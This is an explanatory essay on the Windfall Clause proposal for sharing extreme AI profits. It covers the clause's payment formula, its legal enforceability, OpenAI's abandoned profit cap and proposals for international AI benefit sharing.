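# The Windfall Clause, AI benefit sharing and promises to share the gains of a coalition AGI project

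## The Windfall Clause and the sum a company would owe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the work that people can do. If a group of states built it together in a coalition AGI project, outsiders, whether poor, neutral or hostile, would want to know what they stood to get. The coalition could promise them a share of the gains, but it would have to keep that promise just when it had the most to give away and the least need of anyone's goodwill. The question is whether a few states could make a credible commitment about AGI, meaning a promise that others have reason to expect them to keep even once keeping it has become costly.

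The Windfall Clause is a proposal of this general kind, worked out in some detail, though for companies rather than states. It is a contract in which an AI company would commit, before it is rich, to donate part of any windfall, meaning an annual profit equal to a substantial share of world output, with 1% as the indicative threshold. The Clause is a good place to start because it includes a formula for calculating how much a company would owe.

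### Where the idea came from

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, traces the idea to a page of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford liked it but did nothing with it for some years, because they doubted that company directors could lawfully give away shareholders' money this way. Cullen O'Keefe arrived as an intern in the summer of 2018, researched the law and concluded that they could. He tells this story in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020).

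O'Keefe, Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe then set out the full proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). OpenAI, which might one day sign the contract, was among the funders. O'Keefe had joined the company by then and gave an address there for correspondence. The institute closed in 2024.

O'Keefe and colleagues were concerned that AI could concentrate income. If AI does work that people now do, income shifts from wages to the owners of the machines, and ownership of capital is already concentrated. AI markets may also favour one or a few sellers, since serving another customer costs little and a system trained for one task may prove useful for others. They do not predict this outcome, but they think a modest chance of it is reason enough to prepare. Earlier technologies created jobs as well as destroying them, but AI that could do nearly everything might leave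 many people unemployable through no fault of their own. Retraining would not help them if AI could already do the new work. The Clause would serve as a kind of insurance for these people.

Countries face a similar problem. Poor countries can grow by selling the products of cheap labour, and automation erodes that advantage. A tax on the winning company's profits goes to its host state, which will spend most of the money on its own citizens. A donation can cross borders more easily, and O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that this was one of the main reasons for preferring the Clause to an ordinary corporate tax. O'Keefe also hypothesised that people and countries that can count on a share are less likely to take destabilising action. If that is right, a coalition's promise to share its gains brings benefits long before any money is paid, but only if outsiders believe it.

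O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed the Windfall Clause, call a windfall unlikely though not implausible. They write that they are "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt the Clause, and they would accept a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax in its place.

### The windfall function

The windfall function, the contract's central formula, divides a company's profit for the year, before income tax, by gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output that year. It then applies rising rates to successive slices of the result, as an income tax does. The rates are only an illustration, and O'Keefe said in the interview that he expected something quite different in any final contract.

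| Profit *p*, as % of GWP | Rate on profit within the bracket | Total owed, as % of GWP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1% | 0.01 × (*p* − 0.1) |
| 1 to 10 | 20% | 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1) |
| above 10 | 50% | 1.809 + 0.5 × (*p* − 10) |

The right-hand column is calculated from the rates. A company with profits of exactly 1% of GWP owes 1% of the 0.9% of GWP that falls in the second bracket, or 0.009% of GWP. The formulas below that row add the amount owed on earlier brackets.

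In the first of two examples from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company's profit equals 2% of GWP. The company owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, and 20% of profit between 1% and 2% of GWP. The last two brackets come to 0.009% and 0.2% of GWP, so it owes 0.209% of GWP in total, or about a tenth of its profit.

The second example uses dollar amounts. It supposes that a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, a figure chosen for ease of illustration and not as a forecast. Based on estimates from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, GWP that year will be $268 trillion (both sums are in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% on the last $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. It owes $488.12 billion in total for the year, again about a tenth of what it earned.

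Six aims guided the design, and the table reflects most of them. One is transparency. The brackets work like those of an income tax, so they are easy to follow, and clear terms are easier to enforce. Another is scale-sensitivity. The function measures profit as a share of GWP rather than in dollars because a profit that seems enormous today might seem ordinary in a much larger economy.

The drawback of basing rates on profit as a share of GWP, rather than on absolute profit, is that a company could owe far less if the world economy grew while its profit stayed the same. The second example uses the OECD's estimate of $268 trillion for the 2060 economy, which O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge may leave out growth from advanced AI. If AI doubled that figure to $536 trillion and the company still earned $5 trillion, its profit would be 0.93% of GWP. None of it would fall in the 20% bracket,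 and the company would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion.

The high rates serve a third aim, adequacy, which means that the money should be in proportion to the harm. The rate in the second bracket is low because O'Keefe and colleagues want a company to start paying small amounts well before it earns a windfall. That way, paying becomes normal, and the distributor, the body that receives the money and passes it on, gets practice while the stakes are low. They set the rate at 1% because a typical large American company already gives away about that much of its profit.

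The function is also meant to align incentives, so that a signatory always prefers earning more to earning less. It does this by charging each rate only on the profit inside its bracket. If a company crossing 1% of GWP instead owed 20% of its whole profit, it would keep 0.991% of GWP just below the line but only 0.8% just above it. It would have to earn about 1.24% of GWP to be as well off as it was just below the line, so it would have a reason to hold its profit under 1%. Under the actual brackets, a company keeps at least half of every extra dollar, before tax, however much it earns.

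The last aim is to keep signatories competitive, since a clause that severely weakened them would hand the market to companies that had refused to sign. The 20% rate is slightly below the usual rates of corporate tax, so a windfall company would in effect pay a second layer of tax on part of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues think such a company could bear it. They reason that a company with profits above 10% of GWP would have hardly any competitors left to take advantage.

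### Other ways to set the sum

Profit is an awkward basis for a contract because a company has some control over how much it reports. It can spend more or move money around. For this reason, O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that a trigger based on market value might be better, because a company has much less reason to push down its own share price. But a company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

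The company could also pay in shares. When its profit or market value passed a set level, it would issue new shares to a non-profit body, which would then be entitled to part of all later earnings at the other shareholders' expense. Bonds that convert into shares only on a windfall would have the same effect. Investors may prefer a company that has not signed the clause, but O'Keefe and colleagues think a signatory that pays in shares could reassure them by selling new preferred shares, with a claim on profits ahead of the non-profit's. The non-profit's shares would carry no votes, so it would receive income but have no control over the company.

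In other variants, the rates depend on the signatory. A company with a better chance of a windfall might promise a smaller fraction, since the same promise costs it more in expectation. Another version would cap the total payout on each share and donate the rest, much as OpenAI's capped-profit structure did at the time. The clause could also allow for taxes, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave out such an allowance, only because it is complicated.

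All these versions assume a body with accounts, and some also assume shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues define a "firm" broadly enough to include a nation, but they add in a footnote that the numerator would have to be in different units for anything other than a for-profit company, without suggesting which units. A coalition of states has no pre-tax profit or share price. It might have tax receipts, cheaper public services or a stronger army, and it would have to decide which of these counted before it could promise outsiders 20% of anything.

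### Who would owe money now

O'Keefe and colleagues compared their brackets with real companies and found that hardly any would have owed money. Gross world product (GWP) was about $87 trillion in 2018, according to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*, so the first payments would have started at a profit of $87 billion, or 0.1% of GWP. The profit of Apple, then the most profitable technology company, was roughly 0.06% of GWP. Only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, reached the second bracket, and they could find no company in history that had reached the third.

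Aramco's presence in that list is a little odd for a clause about AI. In a shorter paper of the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) had defined a windfall as profit that no firm could earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. The function has no such test, so it would treat profits from oil and AI alike.

The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* gives $118.35 trillion for 2025, which puts the 0.1% line for that year at about $118 billion. NVIDIA (2026), which designs most of the chips that train and run AI systems, reported income before tax of $141.4 billion in the six months to 26 July 2026 alone. It reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the next three months. It expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If operating income is the same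 share of revenue as in the previous quarter, it will add about $87 billion, bringing NVIDIA's pre-tax profit for the financial year to roughly $306 billion.

That year nearly coincides with 2026, for which the IMF's October forecast, reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), puts gross world product above $128 trillion. NVIDIA's profit would be about 0.24% of that. The first $128 billion would be exempt, and the company would owe 1% of the remaining $178 billion, which is about $1.8 billion, or 0.6% of its profit.

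A good part of NVIDIA's half-year figure came from $23.7 billion in gains on shares it holds in other companies. "Income before income taxes" includes such gains. Counting them adds $237 million to the bill at the 1% rate and would add $4.7 billion at the 20% rate, where a legal dispute over including them would presumably be more likely.

Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet had also crossed the threshold, according to their annual reports for the 2025 financial year. Microsoft was only just above it, and unlike NVIDIA, none of these three companies would have owed as much as half a billion dollars.

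### Would the Clause ever bite?

One objection to the Clause is that no company will ever earn enough to trigger it. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that it is meant for an improbable case and that other policies should deal with the rest. They add that AI might make such profits possible, and that a better function could set lower thresholds. In 2020 this answer relied mostly on imagining future profits, but it can now be compared with actual ones.

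The objection that nobody will owe anything is already wrong. The narrower objection, that nobody will owe a serious amount, still stands, but with weaker support. The 20% rate begins at 1% of GWP, about $1.28 trillion in 2026, and NVIDIA would need a little over four times its present profit to reach it. Its operating income more than doubled in the past year. At that pace, even allowing for growth in the world economy, a company would pass through the whole second bracket in three or four years, which would give the distributor little time to learn how to distribute the money well.

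Profit margins have also changed. To show how remote the top bracket was, O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a profit margin of 20%, which they called unusually high, and calculated that a company earning 10% of GWP would need at least half of the world's revenue. NVIDIA's operating margin is about 67%, and at that margin a company would need revenue closer to 15% of GWP. That share is still enormous and no company is near it, but the calculation is now much weaker evidence that the top bracket is out of reach.

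None of this shows that the growth will last. Some of the demand depends on customers raising money to build AI infrastructure, and in August NVIDIA announced partnerships meant to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for it. Competition from rivals may also reduce NVIDIA's margins.

AI could also be hugely profitable while the Clause raises very little, for example if the profit goes to a company that was never asked to sign. The proposal is aimed chiefly at AI developers, but the clearest example of an AI fortune so far is that of their supplier NVIDIA, which made about 93% of its revenue from data-centre sales in its latest quarter. A clause that only developers had signed would not cover NVIDIA's profits.

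The other is that several companies share the profit. Suppose ten of them each earned 0.9% of GWP. Their combined profit would be 9% of GWP, an unprecedented concentration, but each would owe only 0.008% of GWP, for a total of 0.08%, or about $100 billion at today's scale. A single company earning the same 9% would owe 1.609%, or about $2 trillion. Under the illustrative function, a monopolist would therefore owe twenty times as much as an oligopoly with the same total profit, although the two situations would look much alike to a worker without a job or a country without an AI industry.

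## What would hold a company to its pledge

A company that has not signed owes nothing under any formula, and the best time to ask for a signature is while a windfall still looks unlikely. A company with poor odds gives up little by signing. Any payment would come decades later, if at all, while the benefits start at once. O'Keefe and colleagues expect goodwill from customers, less hostility from governments and easier hiring. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one.

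### What the promise costs on the day of signing

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate this cost for the company in their second example, which would owe $488.12 billion a year from 2060. They assume that it had a 1% chance, as of 2019, of reaching that point and that it would then pay the same sum every year forever. They discount future money at 10% a year. On these assumptions, the promise costs $649 million in 2010 dollars. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars. The comparison slightly overstates the Clause's relative cost, because Gilead's figure covers one year and the $649 million covers every year of payments.

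However, O'Keefe and colleagues discount future payments by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay, where the standard method divides by 1.1, and this makes a large difference over 41 years. By the standard method, an endless series of $488.12 billion payments starting in 2060 was worth about $107.9 billion in 2019. One per cent of that is $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's donations.

That is still affordable for a large technology company. But the figure depends heavily on the odds and on how far away the money is, as the same calculation shows with other inputs:

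| Chance of the windfall | First payment in 41 years | First payment in 10 years | First payment next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $1.08 billion | $20.7 billion | $48.8 billion |
| 10% | $10.8 billion | $207 billion | $488 billion |
| 50% | $53.9 billion | $1.04 trillion | $2.44 trillion |

Delay alone raises the cost of signing. A company that signed in 2026 and still had a 1% chance of the same windfall in 2060 would take on a cost of $2.1 billion, nearly twice the 2019 figure.

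In this example the company gives up about a tenth of its windfall profit whatever its odds, so a likely winner can afford the promise as well as anyone. But the goodwill it gets in return does not grow a thousandfold along with the expected cost, and at some point refusing becomes the obvious choice. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude from this that, because directors answer to shareholders, a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. The companies easiest to recruit may therefore be the least likely to pay.

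### Whether directors may sign, and whether the promise binds

More large American companies are incorporated in Delaware than in any other state, so O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware law. Directors there must act in the company's interest, but under the business judgment rule courts largely defer to the directors' view of that interest, even when the benefit is uncertain or hard to price. Gifts to charity must also be reasonable in size. Delaware's courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the only case on this question, they allowed a gift to a museum that by one valuation came to 15% to 17% of the company's net income.

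A windfall payment could easily exceed the 10% guide. Even the company earning 2% of gross world product would give slightly more than a tenth of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it, and they compare the promise to a grant of stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Nobody judges the grant by that sum, which would have been absurd pay for a company of Facebook's size in 2005, because the options were worth far less at the time.

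The analogy is good, but the argument works only while a company expects the promise to cost it little. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that signing could breach the directors' duties if a windfall were imminent. A company likely to earn the windfall would then have a legal excuse as well as a financial reason not to sign.

Once the directors have signed, contract law governs the pledge. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and the distributor could set up charitable programmes and publicise the company's part in them in return for the money. If the promise were a pure gift, promissory estoppel could still bind the company. Under this doctrine, courts enforce a promise that the maker should have expected others to rely on. American courts apply it generously to charities, though some states, including California and New York, require proof that somebody relied on the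 promise. Creating a distributor to receive the money should be enough proof. Small payments in the early years would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

Shareholders who object have about three years from the signing to sue. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, the Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues rely on, shareholders sued in 1990 over a contract from 1986 under which the company had chartered ships for ten years. They argued that each year under the contract was a new wrong, but the court disagreed and counted from 1986. By that reasoning, a shareholder who first objected to the Clause when payments began would be far too late.

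Chinese company law requires companies to bear social responsibilities. O'Keefe and colleagues find this promising, but they call their own reading of the law preliminary and cursory.

These arguments protect a company against shareholders who object when it wants to pay, but they are less useful when the company itself wants to stop paying.

### Ways out

The simplest way to evade the pledge would be to book the profit in a subsidiary or sister company that never signed it. Companies avoid tax in much this way, but O'Keefe and colleagues think the Clause can be drafted to prevent it. It could bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits, wherever they are earned. The company also could not lawfully avoid the windfall payment by giving its money to shareholders first, because it can pay dividends only from what is left after its debts, which would include the windfall payment.

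It is harder to prevent a signatory from selling its most valuable system to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so the signatory would owe a share of it under the Clause. Shareholders would lose money if the system sold for less than its full value, and directors who agreed to such a sale would be failing in their duty.

This reply depends on the sale price reflecting what the system will earn, and the price in an early sale may not. A sale for $100 billion in 2026 would fall entirely within the exempt bracket, even if the system later earned trillions for its new owner. John Bridge's *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* (2022), written for the EA Forum when Bridge was a law student, describes a version in which the shareholders lose nothing. A majority shareholder believes that one business unit has an 80% chance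 of producing a windfall, and few others know it. The company sells the unit to an outside firm for shares in that firm, then gives those shares to its own shareholders. They keep a stake in any windfall, but the distributor's contract is with the original company, which no longer has one.

The distributor could sue, but Bridge argues that English courts would give it little help. It might ask for damages, the usual remedy. Courts award damages for lost chances, but not for chances that amount to "remote speculation", and a judge might well see a future windfall that way. The distributor might instead ask for specific performance, an order to carry out the contract. Courts refuse such an order if the promise was a pure gift, if damages would be adequate, or if the order would make the company break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. To overcome this last obstacle, the distributor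 would have to prove what the unit was worth on the day of the sale, and that both seller and buyer had acted improperly.

Bridge concludes that breaking the contract would often be the rational choice. If the worst a court can do is order the company to pay what it already owed, plus legal fees, then any real chance of avoiding payment is worth taking. On a bill of $488 billion, a 10% chance of paying nothing is worth nearly $49 billion, far more than the likely legal fees. Bridge leaves out damage to the company's reputation, and limits the point about remoteness to breaches that occur before the company earns the profits. Once a company has earned a windfall and not paid, the loss is no longer speculative.

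The argument that Delaware law allows directors to sign the Clause could weaken a later claim for damages. The Clause's defenders have to argue that a windfall is very unlikely, while a distributor seeking damages for an early breach has to argue that it was likely enough for the promise to have had value. These positions are compatible, since a 1% chance of an enormous sum is both improbable and valuable, but a company's lawyers could still quote the defenders' argument against the distributor in court.

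Bridge suggests several fixes. The contract could state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic possibility, though a court might strike this out as a disguised penalty. A panel of experts could set the damages, but the company would press for sceptics on the panel and would know more than the panel about its own prospects. Payment in a special class of shares looks more promising, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that cannot be bought elsewhere. Bridge covers only English law and recommends consulting an experienced barrister. The critique is best read as a list of problems a draft would have to address.

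Payment in shares was also meant to reassure investors who might prefer companies that had not signed. Larks, a forum user who had spent five years as an equity analyst, doubted this in the comments on *FHI Report*, the forum post that announced the proposal. An investment's value depends on the money it will eventually bring in, so if the Clause takes a fixed part of that money, the form of payment hardly matters. If the company exempted new shares from the Clause, a start-up could sign, raise money for years by selling exempt shares, and finish with only 1% of its stock still covered. O'Keefe accepted that the problem was real. The best answer O'Keefe had heard since was to issue almost worthless shares, ranking behind all others, on the day of signing and hold them in trust.

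The remaining worry is that a company with a windfall would be too powerful for any court. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that such a company might bribe or threaten judges, and that the Clause could only slightly reduce this danger. In a 2020 critique that O'Keefe later posted as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a company earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the contract for that year alone. If the contract's drafters had spent $10 million, the company would outspend them a million to one. Leike found no precedent close to this ratio. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's spent several million dollars against two campaigners who spent about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

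Leike's figures are too high for the illustrative brackets, under which a profit of $11 trillion in today's economy would create a bill of about $2 trillion. Nobody would rationally spend more than that to avoid paying. That is still 200,000 times the drafting budget, but the drafting budget is the wrong comparison, because the people due to receive the $2 trillion would also have every reason to spend heavily, if they could raise the money. More lawyers also probably stop helping beyond a certain point. O'Keefe, who was "not very sold" on the critique, would name a single recipient, so that somebody had a clear interest in suing, and make the company pay that recipient's legal fees.

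### What the host state could take first

A distributor might win every court case and still receive nothing, because the company's home state can tax or nationalise the company. O'Keefe and colleagues say that a private contract cannot override a tax. They hope the Clause would make governments less inclined to seize a company's profits, since other countries and people who expected a share would object.

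Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. The episode shows that a company that fears nationalisation may offer to share its gains, but Union Minière made its offer to the government that could have seized the company, and outsiders got nothing.

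A government might also stop the payments by accident, because the Clause applies to profit before tax. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), Larks pointed out that tax and the Clause together could come to more than 100% of profit. In the top bracket the Clause takes half of each extra dollar, so a 50% tax with no deduction for the donation would take the rest. Charging the Clause on profit after tax would fix this, but it would also let the host state decide how much was left for everyone else. Under either version, the host state can limit what the pledge pays, and foreigners have no vote there.

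### OpenAI's profit cap

No company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. In 2023, Larks knew of no company that had set up a binding trust for the purpose. The closest thing to a real test is the profit cap that OpenAI adopted in 2019 and dropped in 2025.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and found it needed billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond each investor's cap would go to the nonprofit. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

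Critics thought the cap too generous to matter. TechCrunch pointed out that an investor who put in $10 million would have to make $1 billion before the nonprofit received any excess. Later investors negotiated their own limits, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits.

In May 2025 Altman told staff that OpenAI would replace the capped structure with ordinary shares. Altman argued that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI but not with many strong competitors, and that OpenAI would need hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions. The change took effect that October. Fortune (2025) reported that the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose alongside profit, and that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.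 The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, which OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion, in place of its claim to everything above the caps. It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation may have gained from this exchange if OpenAI becomes only a very successful company, because its shares have value from the first dollar of profit. It probably lost if OpenAI's profits become enormous, which is the case the caps were meant for. If OpenAI became worth $50 trillion, a hundred times its value at the time, the Foundation would have $13 trillion and the other shareholders $37 trillion, leaving aside the warrant and any later share issues. The caps might have sent much of that $37 trillion to the Foundation.

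Two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, represented the public's interest in OpenAI's restructuring. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but gave up that plan after Jennings and Bonta intervened. Jennings then secured commitments that the nonprofit would appoint and remove the company's directors, and that its safety committee could halt the release of a model. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the state's consent depends on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit.

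Neither document mentions the profit cap. Jennings and Bonta won real concessions on who controls OpenAI, but the published terms do not preserve the promise about where extreme profits would go. Some critics also doubt that the nonprofit controls the business. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory", because nobody had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business.

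OpenAI's cap ended before any windfall arrived, because the company wanted more capital and the nonprofit entitled to the excess agreed to take something else. The nonprofit also controlled the company, and the two boards overlapped so heavily that Delaware asked for just two directors who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and allowed a year to arrange it. The Clause's critics had feared that a company would hide profits or outspend an opponent in court, neither of which happened here. A Windfall Clause with an independent distributor would be harder to renegotiate, though the distributor might also prefer valuable shares today to a large claim on a windfall that is unlikely to arrive.

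In late 2026 the Foundation has a shareholder's claim on any windfall. It controls the company through a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. California is entitled to 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control. The state can end its agreement with OpenAI only if both sides consent in writing.

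## What could be shared, and who would receive it

O'Keefe and colleagues are less specific about who would distribute the Windfall Clause money than about the formula for what a company would owe, but they sketch three possible distributors. Each might have hundreds of billions of dollars to give away in a single year, so much of the design is meant to keep any one government from taking control of the money.

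### Three designs for a distributor

In the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts in fields such as public health and economics would make grants to the projects that do most for human welfare per dollar. These experts would come from and live in different countries, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. Several would have to agree to each grant, perhaps in anonymous votes. The fund could also cap what any one country received, so that a government would gain little by corrupting one of them.

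Usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore borrow an idea from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. The fund's charter would give an outside "contract plaintiff" the right to monitor the managers and sue them. Two attorneys general did intervene in OpenAI's restructuring, but each answers to the voters of one American state, which fits poorly with a fund meant to serve the world.

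Every living person, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary of the Windfall Trust. Its trustees would decide how much to pay out and how much to invest for later, and beneficiaries could hold them to their legal duties. The trust's main protection against capture is that the Clause could set up several trusts in different countries and stop paying any that a government had seized. The trust could also offer to buy the company, which would return some of the money to investors and might make them less hostile to the plan.

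The AI for Good Fund would apply AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets on poverty, health and other problems. An oversight body would divide the money among "pods", each working in a field such as health or infrastructure. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives would sit on this body, which could release money only to the pods. O'Keefe and colleagues justify the fund mainly by the broad international support the goals already have. But governments that agree on ending hunger may still disagree about which country's farmers to help first. The pods would also need AI systems, quite possibly from the company paying the windfall. That company could deduct donated services from what it owes, but only if a pod had asked for them.

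The safeguards in all three designs assume that the threat comes from one state, though O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing host countries that are unlikely to coordinate with many of the others. This condition would matter much more if a coalition were paying, because managers from five member states would look diverse but might answer to the same bloc.

### Sharing technology as well as money

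A windfall may never come, and countries want more from AI than cash. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 paper by Dennis, Manning and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers a wider set of options. The Centre was part of the Future of Humanity Institute when it published the Windfall Clause. The paper defines benefit sharing as efforts to widen and speed up other countries' access to the economic and social gains from AI. A country could share the resources used to make AI, access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds.

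The resources that could be shared include data, skilled people and computing power. States could pool computing power, as they pooled resources for particle physics at the CERN laboratory, and let developers in poorer countries use it. The same chips can train a new model, adapt an old one to a local language or run an application. The main danger is that somebody uses them to build something harmful. The chips are also of limited use to a country without engineers, and engineers tend to leave. In 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there.

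Companies could widen access by charging less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do for some products. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Recipients with access don't have to pay to develop a model themselves, and the company may gain new customers. But access also makes a powerful system available to people who want to use it for cyberattacks or weapons.

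Governments could share the proceeds by taxing AI profits and spending part of the revenue on foreign aid. Recipients can use money for whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI, but getting it to them is difficult. If the money goes through the recipient's government, officials may divert it. If donors pay citizens directly, they are deciding how another country allocates its resources, which people there may reasonably resent when the sums are large.

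Dennis and colleagues ask whether every state should get the same amount, whether the money should follow population, and whether the poorest should get more. O'Keefe and colleagues asked almost the same questions five years earlier, and neither group answers them. The choice greatly affects how much each person would get. If a company earned 2% of gross world product in 2026, it would owe about $268 billion under the illustrative brackets. An equal split among the world's 8.3 billion people would give each person $32. Dividing the money among only the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty would give each of them about $380. An equal split among the 193 member states of the United Nations would provide almost $140,000 for each resident of Tuvalu and less than a dollar for each Indian.

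### Why the motives conflict

Some supporters of benefit sharing want economic growth in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, which is a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms. Governments with advanced AI industries may have geopolitical motives, such as winning allies, gaining customers or getting other states to accept safety rules.

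Suppose such a government offers a poorer country free use of its best model, on condition that the country develops no competing model and buys cloud services from nobody else. The offer might quickly improve hospitals and schools, which is good for growth, and it suits the giver's foreign policy. But it is bad for self-determination, because the country would depend on a system it cannot replace. Offering chips and training instead would leave the country more independent, but the giver might be equipping a competitor, and patients and pupils would wait longer for any benefit.

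Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect geopolitics to dominate benefit sharing, so that it reinforces the power of the United States and China. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research but usually failed to obtain the benefits, including pandemic products, despite several international agreements. They would look for countries with enough bargaining power to demand better terms. Their main candidate is India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market at the time.

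### Objections to sharing

Markets might spread AI without any help. By the start of 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Llama 2, a free model from Meta, and the price of using leading models was falling fast. Dennis and colleagues reply that heavy use was still expensive. Sending a million tokens (fragments of words) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, and getting a million back cost about $18, or 17% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. This reply weakens as prices fall. But they also point out that roughly a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, which cheaper models would not fix. Cheap access also spreads the use of AI but not the developer's profits, which still go to its shareholders.

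A more serious worry is that sharing would spread dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm could outweigh the benefits, and that poorer countries would have fewer resources to deal with it. They suggest keeping some control over how people use the technology. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict harmful uses, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. A cloud provider can check whether a customer is using shared computing power to train a risky model. Narrow tools for medicine or farming raise fewer concerns than general-purpose systems.

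The same controls make coercion easier. A country that runs public services on a foreign model has little bargaining power if the supplier threatens to withdraw it. A powerful state could also restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Dennis and colleagues see a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose restrictions improved security but left a lasting inequality between states with nuclear weapons and those without.

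They propose involving poorer countries in designing the schemes and backing the promises with credible assurances, but they leave the content of those assurances to future talks. Involvement in the design is worth having, but it does not stop a supplier from switching off the service ten years later. A supplier's ability to punish disobedience grows with its ability to prevent misuse. Money already paid avoids much of this problem, although a recipient could spend it on chips, and a giver can still threaten to withhold the next payment.

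### Combining access with safety

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin initiative, defines benefit sharing as a fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues treat proliferation mostly as a risk of sharing, whereas preventing it is one of this framework's aims. That makes the framework look more like a bargain, in which countries might accept limits on dangerous AI along with a share of the benefits.

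Adan and colleagues also set out prerequisites for readiness among "Global Majority" states, a term for the countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most people live. Wiaterek and Snoeij, two of Adan's co-authors, earlier blamed slow AI adoption in these countries partly on gaps in education, poor infrastructure, technical limitations and uncertain regulation. Readiness is a sensible concern, since a country without reliable electricity can do little with a data centre. But a supplier could also use a lack of readiness as an excuse for delay, so it matters who decides when a country is ready.

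*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes specific mechanisms, which the initiative recommended for the AI summit that India was to host in February 2026. They came from a workshop whose participants contributed to the initiative's white paper on benefit sharing. One is a public infrastructure for AI, inspired by India's shared digital payment system, that would offer datasets, multilingual models and software interfaces for other countries to adapt. Indian supercomputers would host the models and provide computing credits. A country that used the infrastructure would depend less on American or Chinese suppliers but more on India.

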